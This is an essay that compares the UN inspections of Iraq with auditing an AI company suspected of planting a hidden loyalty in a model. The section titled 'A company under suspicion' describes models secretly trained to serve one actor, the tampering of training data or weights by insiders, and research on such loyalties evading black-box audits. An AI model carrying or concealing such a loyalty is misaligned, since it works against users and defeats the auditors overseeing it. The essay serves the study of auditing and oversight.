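# Lessons from the UN Inspections of Iraq for Auditing Organizations That Conceal

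## What were the UN inspections of Iraq, and why compare a company with them?

From 1991 to 1998, and again from November 2002 to March 2003, international inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and for long-range missiles. The United Nations Security Council ordered the search at the end of the 1991 Gulf War, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq's government had secret programs in all these fields. It hid parts of them, secretly destroyed others, and for years gave the inspectors false accounts. By March 2003 the weapons no longer existed, but several governments still believed they did, and a US-led force invaded Iraq that month.

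The inspectors spent years inside an organization that was working against them. After the invasion, other investigators could examine what remained of it, so it is possible to compare what each tactic found with what was really there. An auditor inside an AI company whose leaders were under suspicion would face a similar opponent, but without the benefit of hindsight.

### The terms of the ceasefire

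The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* on 3 April 1991, by 12 votes to 1, and made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's accepting its terms. The terms covered far more than finished weapons. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, the stocks of agents to fill them, their components, and every facility for research, development, support or manufacture. It also had to give up ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers and the plants that made or repaired them. It had to renounce nuclear weapons, weapon-usable nuclear material and the means of producing either.

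Iraq first had to declare, within 15 days, the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list. Inspectors would then check the declaration on the ground, and they could add sites they chose themselves. Iraq would hand over what they found for destruction or removal, or would destroy it while they watched, as with the missiles. Long-term monitoring would follow, to prevent Iraq from secretly rebuilding.

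The arrangement depended on sanctions. Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The Council would review the ban on selling to Iraq, which exempted medicine and food, every sixty days based on the government's conduct. Iraq could therefore get relief from the oil embargo only by satisfying the Council that nothing remained, which no single disclosure, however large, could do.

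Almost everyone expected the inspections to be short. The resolution gave officials 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out, and Robert Kelley, a former deputy leader of the nuclear inspectors, recalls a presumption that 90 days might be enough (Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Iraq's first declaration ended that expectation. On 18 April, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied having any biological weapons program, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Kelley writes that Iraq's nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only activities that inspectors had known about before the war.

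### Three inspection bodies

The Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to deal with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. No international system of on-site inspection existed in any of these three fields in 1991, as UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) points out. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and went on paying their salaries. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, took over.

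The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for nuclear inspection and formed a special Action Team to do it. The team worked outside the agency's normal structure and reported only to its director general and the Security Council. It was kept separate because the IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as an overview in The Conversation notes, had not detected the weapons program.

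In May 1991 the UN and Iraq exchanged letters that set out the inspectors' rights. Inspectors could travel freely, enter declared and undeclared sites without notice, copy records, photograph anything, interview people, and send samples abroad for analysis. These rights became known as "anytime, anywhere", which slightly overstates them. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a frank review by the inspectors themselves, notes that the mandate also referred to respecting Iraq's rights and sovereignty, and that Iraq used this to contest visits to military, intelligence and presidential sites. By August 1991 the Security Council had to restate its demand, this time for "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" and for "full, final and complete disclosure". *U.N. Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991) reports that the vote was 15 to 0.

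The UN designed the inspections on the assumption that Iraq would declare its weapons and inspectors would verify the declarations. When the declarations turned out to be false, the inspectors had to investigate instead, searching for documents and questioning scientists about things Iraq had never mentioned.

UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes, and did not return. ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* reports that three weeks later the United States admitted that inspectors had installed equipment used to spy on Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein. The successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), was partly a response to that kind of problem. Its head, Hans Blix, recruited nearly all of his staff on UN contracts, and governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not get any back. The Council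 on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections 1991 1998* describes UNMOVIC as weaker than UNSCOM until the UN Security Council gave it new powers in November 2002.

The last body to search for Iraq's weapons was the Iraq Survey Group, which the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up after the invasion. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who was responsible for the group's final report. Unlike the UN inspectors, the group worked in an occupied country with no government to obstruct it. It found no remaining weapons of mass destruction (Iraq Survey Group, 2004). Even so, Britain's Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation of the war, quotes a note in which Duelfer called the possibility of leftover weapons small but real enough to keep checking.

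| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later | UNSCOM |
| May–June 1991 | The IAEA and then UNSCOM begin inspections | UNMOVIC |
| 23–28 June 1991 | Iraqi personnel fire warning shots as inspectors pursue vehicles carrying nuclear equipment | UNSCOM |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits to secretly destroying undeclared missiles and chemical munitions | UNMOVIC |
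| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, head of Iraq's military industries, defects; Iraq hands over hidden records | UNMOVIC |
| 13 November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American staff to leave | UNSCOM |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq stops all UNSCOM inspections; the inspectors leave on 16 December | ABC 17 News |
| 17 December 1999 | The Security Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC | ABC 17 News |
| November 2002 | Resolution 1441 strengthens UNMOVIC's powers, and inspections resume | Council on Foreign Relations |
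| March 2003 | Inspections end as the US-led invasion begins | Kelley |
| 30 September 2004 | The Iraq Survey Group issues its final report | Iraq Survey Group |

### A company under suspicion

Suppose a government has reason to think that the leaders of an AI company ordered their staff to give a model a hidden loyalty, meaning that the model was secretly trained to serve a particular person or group against the interests of its users or the public. Most researchers call this a "secret loyalty". *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having one if somebody intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody disclosed this to the people who use, operate or audit it. The beneficiary may be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. The loyalty could be narrow, with one password triggering one fixed act, or broad, with the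 model looking for opportunities to help the beneficiary in every conversation and choosing for itself how to do so.

Such a suspicion could be hard to confirm or rule out, as an episode from July 2025 shows. Users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. That may well be right, but the behavior alone was not enough to establish whether it was intended, and xAI held the records that might have been.

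*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks hostile states as the most probable source of tampering and insiders as moderately probable. It still singles out executives because so little stands in their way. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that is supposed to catch the abuse.

An investigator would want four kinds of evidence. The first is the model's weights, the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. They are stored in files on servers the company owns or rents, and its own engineers decide who can open them. Nobody can yet determine a model's purposes from its weights with any certainty. The files the company shows an investigator also may not be the ones in use. Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could train a corrupted model separately and substitute it for the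 legitimate one. They propose using a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

The natural place to plant a loyalty is the data from post-training, the later stages of training, in which examples and feedback shape how a model behaves. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less strictly than the public text used earlier in training. The research teams that hold the data answer to the executives.

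Training logs record which data and settings the company used to train the model and how the model's errors fell along the way. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Crudely altering the weights afterward would leave a visible break in this record, but instilling a loyalty through ordinary training might not.

Finally, access records show who logged in, who changed a dataset or code, and who approved the change. The security team normally keeps them. They come closest to showing who gave the order, so a guilty executive would care about them most.

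It matters a great deal whether an auditor can examine this material or can only question the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models with a narrow loyalty to one politician. Auditors who only questioned the models from outside mostly missed the loyalty, and did somewhat better once they knew whom the model served. Checks of the training data found the planted examples, but those checks were run on the real data, and a company with something to hide would choose which data to show.

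### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, the suspect holds the evidence. Iraq's soldiers guarded the buildings that held its weapons and files, and an AI developer's staff run the systems that hold its model weights and logs. If the company rents computers, the cloud provider will also have some records, but the company still runs the training.

The organization under inspection also has power over the witnesses. The scientists who could have explained Iraq's programs worked for the state that was hiding them, just as the engineers who could explain a training run depend on the company's leaders for their jobs and often for very valuable shares.

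Inspectors in Iraq started with declarations written by the government they suspected, and looked for flaws in them. Outsiders who want to know how a company trained a model also start with whatever the company has chosen to write down.

Innocent organizations also have secrets. UNMOVIC concedes that some of Iraq's protests about sensitive sites seemed, at least on the surface, to reflect legitimate concerns, and any company would want to protect trade secrets and customers' data from outsiders. Refusing access to inspectors or auditors is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

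### Where the comparison strains

Iraq had lost a war and, under sanctions and the threat of renewed bombing, accepted terms that Kelley ranks among the most intrusive ever forced on a defeated state. A company and its employees have lawyers, property rights and access to courts, and an official who wants the company's files will normally need consent, a statute or a warrant. UNMOVIC doubted in its own review that "anytime, anywhere" powers would be a model even for future arms inspections, so it would be rash to assume that auditors of a private firm would have them.

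The evidence also differs in kind. In June 1991 inspectors tried to intercept Iraqi vehicles carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Moving such equipment takes trucks, which people can see. An engineer can copy a model's weights to another server, or delete a log, without leaving the desk, though backups and stray copies tend to survive in forgotten places. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical readings that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, while no comparable test yet exists for the dangers inside an AI system.

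A third, less discussed difference is that a company under suspicion may have done nothing wrong, so its auditors risk accusing the innocent. In 1991 nobody doubted that Iraq had forbidden weapons, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and declared some within weeks of the ceasefire. The open question was how much more it had. A company's auditors would start roughly where the inspectors of 2002 did, looking for something that might not exist.

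### Who has made the comparison before

Many people have looked to arms control for ways to check on AI, nearly always with treaties in mind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways countries could check each other's claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty, with precedents from nuclear and chemical inspection. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on data from 33 arms treaties and acknowledge that arms inspection is a poor fit for AI. They observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical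 model or a cyberweapon.

Iraq is a useful case because its consent counted for so little. Treaties are a poor guide to inspecting a hostile suspect because their parties have agreed to inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA, for example, works by consent and cannot enforce anything alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention does allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site even if the host objects, but states have avoided using them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has ever been carried out.

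Researchers have also written about auditing companies, but they mostly assume that the company will cooperate. Scher and Thiergart mention in passing that their methods could serve domestic regulation of companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go much further and propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information and four levels of assurance. Such audits would resemble the inspections of South Africa more than those of Iraq. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and in 1993 invited the IAEA to confirm it. Kelley recalls that the inspectors drove rental cars and picked their own hotels. An auditor who suspects the chief executive should expect less cooperation.

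## How did Iraq hide its weapons programs?

Iraq hid its programs mainly by admitting to part of them. Its April 1991 declaration left out most of its weapons. Over the following months it moved some of what it had withheld, destroyed much of it in secret, and gave the most valuable papers to security units that answered to the presidency. UNSCOM pieced this together slowly, with some mistakes. After the 2003 invasion, detained officials and captured records confirmed parts of its account and contradicted others.

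### The declarations of April 1991

Iraq had already scattered many of the weapons by the ceasefire. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the weapons plants had worked with the air force and the missile command before the war to disperse chemical and biological bombs and warheads. In the spring of 1991 Saddam Hussein's office collected reports on what the armed forces still had.

A high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then decided to give up only part of Iraq's weapons programs. UNSCOM described the decision in its last full report, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). UNSCOM had no minutes of the meeting and deduced the policy partly from what Iraq's first declarations left out. In UNSCOM's interpretation, Iraq offered its least modern weapons, understated its chemical program,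 and concealed both its ability to build long-range missiles and its entire biological program.

Iraqi records that US-led forces captured in 2003 broadly support this account. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on them, recounts that Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, argued for declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Kamel told Jafar D. Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear disclosure, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

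In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, Butler (1998) compared what Iraq had declared with what it had withheld.

| Weapons | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational long-range missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
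| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

Butler's missile figure is lower than the 53 in the April declaration, probably because he counted only operational missiles. Iraq had kept about two-thirds of its missile force and more than half of its chemical weapons. But it had still declared 38,000 chemical weapons, and a declaration of that size did not look like a refusal to cooperate.

Iraq also had to make its weapons plants look harmless. The best evidence of how it did so is a paper from Al Atheer, the plant where it meant to design and build a nuclear weapon. Inspectors found the paper among the Haidar farm documents, the boxes of weapons records that Iraq led them to at a chicken farm in August 1995. It records instructions from a "high-level committee" for the plant's staff to remove evidence of their real work, take files to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories, and hold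 mock inspections.

Butler dated the paper to 4 April 1991, the day after the Security Council adopted the ceasefire terms. If the January 1999 United Nations letter gives the title correctly, that date cannot be quite right, because the title describes a report on the plant's achievements up to 7 June 1991. Perhaps the orders date from April and the report that recorded them dates from June. In both accounts, UNSCOM dated the orders to April, attributed them to a committee, and reported that someone wrote them down.

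Staff at Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, passed it off as a factory for single-cell protein, a foodstuff made from microbes. In August 1991 they cleaned the equipment, and officials rehearsed answers to the questions they expected. Inspectors who came in September saw a fake laboratory and met a "director" who really was an expert on single-cell protein. He later admitted he had not been working on any such project at the time. Iraq kept up this story until July 1995.

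### Destruction as a cover

The plan to keep the weapons themselves lasted about three months. On 28 June 1991 inspectors photographed undeclared nuclear equipment at Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. Iraq admitted in 1996 that on 30 June 1991 it had formed a High Level Committee, chaired by Aziz, to decide what to do about everything it had retained. On 7 July 1991 it declared its nuclear program, part of which the inspectors had already seen.

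UNSCOM understood that the same committee also chose to destroy weapons and records secretly, without inspectors present, a step that became known as unilateral destruction. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam gave Kamel the order in July, after the inspections proved more thorough than anyone in Baghdad had expected. The two accounts are compatible if the committee recommended the step and Saddam approved it.

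Crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted other parts in foundries, sent the ingots to scrap yards, and threw gyroscope parts from the missiles' guidance systems into rivers and canals. Iraq did not tell the inspectors about this until March 1992, after UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. Years later Iraq wrote to the Security Council that "no written and no visual records were kept", which was at best incomplete. Iraq had produced an inventory of the destroyed missiles in late 1995, and the Iraq Survey Group recovered an Iraqi accounting, reportedly never disclosed to the UN, that listed the serial number of every Scud missile Iraq had imported.

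Iraq destroyed weapons secretly, even though the Security Council had ordered their destruction, because doing so openly would have meant admitting that its April declaration was false. Aziz feared that such an admission would give the United States a pretext to attack. *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites a similar CIA assessment from 2004, according to which Iraq expected the inspections to end quickly and destroyed the evidence to make its false declaration true, at least in a legalistic sense. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that both new revelations and continued denial then made the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

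UNSCOM eventually settled on a darker explanation, that Iraq had destroyed some things so that it could claim to have destroyed everything. To see why partial destruction is such a good cover, consider how the inspectors kept their accounts. They drew up a material balance for each kind of weapon, comparing what Iraq had acquired with what had become of it:

acquired = used + destroyed + still held

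Foreign suppliers could confirm much of what Iraq had acquired. Inspectors could count what it openly held, and outsiders had tracked many of the missiles it fired in its wars. But only Iraq knew what it had destroyed in secret, so it could choose whatever figure made the totals match. It could report a hidden missile as one it had destroyed and buried in the desert. Real wreckage made this believable, and the wreckage was hard to count because Iraq had used explosives and furnaces to destroy the weapons. A company that had deleted some of its training records could likewise claim to have deleted any record an auditor asked for.

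The cover worked for some time. UNSCOM examined the remains in 1992 and found them partly consistent with the programs Iraq admitted to at the time. It did not treat the destruction as a deception in its own right until after 1995.

Later evidence partly supports each explanation. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, as the CIA's reading implies. But it had also used the destruction to hide machine tools, documents and technical achievements, as UNSCOM suspected.

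### The missile count

In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 Scud missiles, including the longer-range version it called Al Hussein. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's report of that October, put the number at 83, six fewer than Iraq had declared.

Iraq declared six more missiles destroyed than it had actually destroyed. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq did this to cover up secret engine and flight tests and its efforts to build its own missiles, rather than to keep six missiles. Iraq had imported 819 missiles, and its entries had to add up to that number because the Soviet supplier gave UNSCOM the delivery figures and engine serial numbers. Presumably, Iraq left the secret tests out of the "used" column and added the missiles used in them to the "destroyed" column, where nobody would ask what they had been for.

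Iraq was protecting its knowledge of how to make missile engines. Outsiders had known that it could build the body of a Scud, but George reported in the aviation press that they had thought it depended on Soviet engines. A country that can make both can replace the missiles it has lost.

Iraq later revised the count. Its final version listed 819 missiles: 8 used before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War, plus 48 destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision and 85 destroyed in secret. Inspectors dug up the wreckage in 1996 and 1997 and identified engine remnants from 83 of the 85. The match with the earlier 83 may be a coincidence. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 had been effectively accounted for. Almost all the imported missiles were gone, but Iraq's false account of six missiles had already forced UNSCOM to re-examine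 everything Iraq had said about its secret destruction.

Iraq manipulated the warhead count more crudely. In April 1992 it showed inspectors what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads. They counted 43 nose cones, which seemed close enough. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of the cones, using debris from conventional warheads. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical. The other 25 were biological, and in 1992 Iraq still denied having any biological weapons. Because the total was correct, checking it alone would not have exposed the lie.

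### The villa and the riverbed

In July 1991 Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, one of the units closest to Saddam, received orders to hide production equipment and critical parts for Iraq's own Scud engines. The shipment had been diverted from the secret destruction. The major kept it at a private villa in Abu Ghraib until March 1992, when the Guard moved it elsewhere. That same month, Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed what it had held back. Iraq had never declared the villa, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who took part in hiding the shipment.

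In response to UNSCOM's investigation, Iraq said that Kamel had ordered the deception and that the goods came from Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit. By this account, ten semi-trailers carried engine parts to the Tikrit area in July 1991, crews blew up and buried the contents of nine at Al Alam, and the tenth was hidden near Baghdad.

UNSCOM then checked aerial images of Al Alam from that month, which showed more than 100 vehicles there between 1 and 7 July, the week after the inspectors photographed the nuclear equipment. The vehicles stayed until 18 July and had dispersed by 22 July, when the images first showed destruction.

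Inspectors could account for only 12 of the about 100 tonnes of material that Iraq said it had destroyed at Al Alam. In late 1997, Iraq said that it had dug up some of the parts in the spring of 1992 and melted them. Inspectors then looked for the ingots from five rounds of melting, but could verify only 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq then said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals. In July 1998, it admitted that it had been misleading UNSCOM about these events for two years.

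Iraq never told UNSCOM what the other 90 or so vehicles were carrying. Butler raised the possibility of a much greater diversion, which was reasonable given the villa. But the images didn't show what was in the trucks, and investigators after 2003 found no hidden missile force that the trucks might have been moving.

### Who did the hiding

UNSCOM called the people, orders and security units that hid Iraq's weapons programs the "concealment mechanism". It developed the idea after Kamel's defection in 1995, when it realized that Iraq had deceived it for four years. It began by asking what hiding the programs would require. Only the weapons industry knew which items mattered. Buying parts secretly abroad required front companies, which the intelligence service had run in the 1980s. Moving crates required trucks and drivers that the leadership could trust, and images from 1991 showed the Special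 Republican Guard's vehicles moving nuclear equipment. UNSCOM came to believe that the Special Security Organization, one of the regime's main security agencies, directed the operation.

Iraq hid its weapons records in a similar way. It later told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had instructed the directors of the weapons sites to pack their important documents, mainly those on production methods, and hand them to representatives of the special security organizations. According to the October 1995 United Nations note, the directors received no written orders or receipts. A director questioned later could truthfully say that he no longer had the papers and did not know where they were.

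The Iraq Survey Group heard a fuller account, in which the first deliveries took place in April and May. Security officers from the weapons industry drove truckloads of documents to a meeting point in Baghdad and handed the trucks over to the Special Security Organization and the Guard. Other staff hid the nuclear program's papers separately. For a while, some of those papers traveled back and forth in a railroad car between Baghdad and Hadithah, in the west of the country. The documents later went to a Guard officer's house.

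These units also protected Saddam, so searching them meant entering the most sensitive places in the country. Iraq could therefore object to a search whether or not anything was hidden there.

When the scheme began to be exposed in August 1995, Iraq blamed Kamel, who had just fled to Jordan. Aziz told the inspectors that Kamel had hidden information without the senior leadership's knowledge. The committee's orders in the Al Atheer paper make that hard to believe. In 1998 Amer al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, named the people who had decided how to deal with UNSCOM. He included Aziz and himself, but not Kamel.

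Iraq tried hardest to keep its expertise. Saddam's secretary, writing in detention after the invasion, recalled Saddam telling the scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Saddam also told the heads of state companies to stop key weapons scientists from leaving Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group took this as a sign that he meant to restart the programs once sanctions ended. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that he kept that option open only briefly and then cared more about getting the sanctions lifted.

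UNSCOM's inferences, Iraq's admissions and the later findings do not always agree, and they deserve different degrees of trust.

| Question | UNSCOM inferred | Iraq admitted | Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the hiding in 1991? | A senior committee, through the Special Security Organization | Kamel; from 1996, also a High Level Committee | Kamel and Saddam's son Qusay, through several security and military units |
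| What did the Special Republican Guard do? | A great deal | A little, in support | It hid enrichment equipment, missiles and technical documents |
| Did the hiding stop in 1995? | No | Yes | No; Iraq went on clearing sites and hiding sensitive papers |
| Did forbidden weapons remain in 1998? | Quite possibly | No | No |

UNSCOM was broadly right about who had done the hiding, but it wrongly suspected that they must still have weapons because they were still hiding things. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had resigned in 1998, went further than UNSCOM's official reports. In a talk summarized by the Washington Institute, he said Iraq had between five and twelve operational missiles, taken apart and dispersed, and all the components of three nuclear weapons except the cores. Nobody found any of these after the invasion.

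The later findings also have weaknesses. Much of the testimony came from detained officials, who had good reason to blame Kamel and Qusay, both of whom were dead.

### What the hiding left behind

Every step in the concealment created new evidence, and much of it lay beyond Iraq's control. Iraq said, for example, that 15 special warheads had arrived at a place called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that its crews had destroyed them there the next day. An aerial photograph from 9 July shows no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also said that it had destroyed some missile launchers in July. Its experts took inspectors to the exact spots, and the inspectors marked them with crosses that could be seen from the air. UNSCOM then compared the spots with its older pictures and found that nothing had happened there in July. Iraq, which had coached its witnesses for six years to repeat the July date, changed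 it to October. The new date meant that Iraq had kept working launchers for three months after it claimed to have destroyed them.

Inspectors found weapons debris that did not match Iraq's declarations. In August 1997 they found pieces of special warheads at a site that Iraq had never listed. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up somewhere else, carried them a kilometer and reburied them two meters deep. Six months later it admitted that the place was a separate destruction site. Laboratories found breakdown products of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with any chemical agent.

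The Iraqis who hid the weapons programs put some of their concealment in writing. In March 1998 inspectors obtained a document about a February 1993 meeting at Al Atheer, a factory that had made missile launchers. The factory agreed to keep no official papers related to UNSCOM's work, to move documents to "alternative sites", and to destroy those it called "soiled". Iraq had always maintained that the factory gave up all its papers for destruction in 1991, so UNSCOM suspected that more such orders existed. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) reproduces UNSCOM's list of the documents it requested, including the directive to mislead the inspectors, the orders assigning Guard personnel to hide material, and the minutes of the High Level Committee. Iraq replied that no such documents existed. The Al Atheer document makes that doubtful, although officials who collected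 whole archives without giving receipts may well have issued other orders only by word of mouth.

Missing records could also be informative. UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit for records of the vehicles at Al Alam and found none, which was strange for a movement of that size in a country full of checkpoints. It did learn that convoys controlled by Special Security could pass those checkpoints without documents.

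## What did surprise inspections and document seizures achieve in Iraq?

Surprise inspections gave the UN its best early evidence that Iraq was trying to build a nuclear weapon. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and in September they carried weapon design papers out of an office building in Baghdad. Later raids found much less. Iraqi intelligence often knew where the inspectors were going, and by then Iraq had destroyed most of what they were looking for. From 1994 a system of cameras, tags and regular visits probably did more than the raids to stop Iraq from starting again.

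### Arriving without warning

In Iraq, no-notice inspections, which the site's operators did not know about beforehand, were usually also challenge inspections, because the ceasefire terms gave the government no right to be warned or to refuse.

In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996) describes a typical search from his experience as an UNSCOM inspector. The team studied a site map that analysts had drawn from aerial photographs, then took a roundabout route to keep its Iraqi escorts from guessing the destination until the last moment. On arrival, the inspectors told the staff not to leave, while helicopters hovered over the perimeter to catch anyone removing things. The inspectors searched the buildings, questioned the staff, and took samples at some chemical and biological plants.

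In practice Iraq usually had some warning. Inspectors drove themselves, but Kelley recalls that Iraqi government cars followed them and radioed ahead. Distant sites required a helicopter, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defenses. The inspectors named a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but officials with something to hide inside that block still knew they should hurry.

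Iraqi hosts were polite during some surprise inspections. GulfLINK (1997), a US Defense Department collection of Gulf War records, includes an inspector's account of an unannounced visit to Al Sahra Air Base in Tikrit, where the team's briefers thought there might be Scud missiles. The commander served tea, explained what the base did, and led the inspectors' bus around the perimeter in his own car.

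Outside Iraq, governments have hardly used such powers. No government has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, even after the April 2018 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. A US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

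The IAEA has a similar power, called a special inspection. Kelley counts two minor uses, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency has in practice lost the right by neglecting it. Demanding a special inspection could set off a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers to arrange a "transparency visit" with the host's consent. The evidence on how surprise works against a government that resists therefore comes largely from Iraq.

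### The trucks at Fallujah

When the first nuclear inspectors reached Tuwaitha, the research center that Iraq had declared, nearly all the records were gone. In a report that the United Nations published in July 1991, the inspectors wrote that Iraqi authorities had already cleared away buildings that might have housed important work.

US intelligence analysts also had images of large saucer-shaped objects that they could not explain. Tucker recounts that a human source helped the second inspection team recognize them as magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Iraq loaded its calutrons onto flatbed trucks and drove them from Tuwaitha to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed the cargo on the way, but guards kept them out of the barracks until after the trucks had left.

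US satellites then helped UNSCOM's headquarters in New York find the trucks at a military transport depot in Fallujah, and headquarters sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived on 28 June just as the trucks were driving out, chased them, and photographed the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Tucker places this encounter at Fallujah, though some accounts place the photographs at Abu Ghraib.

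Nine days later, Iraq declared its nuclear program. It had taken the machines apart to hide them, and after it was caught, it laid the pieces out in a field for inspection. A photograph on exportcontrols.info shows them there.

The surprise visit to Abu Ghraib itself failed because guards delayed the inspectors long enough for Iraq to keep its calutrons from them. But the visit frightened Iraq into moving the equipment, and the inspectors succeeded because calutrons are so large that overhead surveillance could detect them on the roads.

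### The car park

The Action Team also searched for documents, which are much easier to move than calutrons. According to a United Nations chronology, this search, the sixth nuclear inspection, ran from 22 to 30 September 1991 and targeted buildings that held records of the nuclear program. US intelligence had identified the buildings. According to Kelley, Americans led the raids and made up about 90 percent of the team, and many members could read Arabic, which they needed because they had only minutes to decide which of thousands of pages to take.

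The raids began before dawn. On 23 September the team found nuclear papers in a Baghdad building, but Iraqi soldiers took the papers back and held the inspectors for more than 12 hours, as the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes (1991) reported. The next day the team raided a second building, which Tucker calls the Nuclear Design Center, and found papers and microfilm about nuclear weapon design. This time the inspectors refused to hand over the documents. Soldiers kept them in the car park for four days before the government let them leave with the documents.

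Iraq complained to the Security Council the same day. In its *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1991), it accused the team of exceeding its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Investigators can use such files to learn who worked on the program and whom to question, but an innocent employer would also want to protect them.

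The most valuable finds were two progress reports on the weapons program, both in Arabic. A searcher recognized what they were, and the team quickly smuggled them out of the country. Translators in Vienna worked through them carefully, and Kelley writes that they were key to the inspections for years afterward. The team also took tens of thousands of pages of telexes, tenders and purchase orders, many in English. These later helped trace Iraq's suppliers.

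Seized documents are weak evidence if their owner can claim they are fake. In October the next team questioned Iraqi officials about the reports, and Iraq wrote a letter that the inspectors took as confirmation that the documents were genuine. According to the inspectors' report, published in French by the United Nations, Iraq also acknowledged that its earlier declaration that Al Atheer was built only for materials research was untrue. The inspectors concluded that Iraqi scientists had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but did not yet have a working design.

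After the admission, Iraq confirmed what the inspectors could already prove but volunteered little else. According to another United Nations document, a later team pressed for details and got vague, general answers, especially when its questions drew on the captured reports.

### How Iraq learned to expect the inspectors

On 5 July 1992, UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad after a tip that it held missile records. Iraq refused. The standoff lasted 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action and Iraq allowed a full inspection. Tucker does not report that the inspectors found anything. Any records in the building could have been removed during the standoff.

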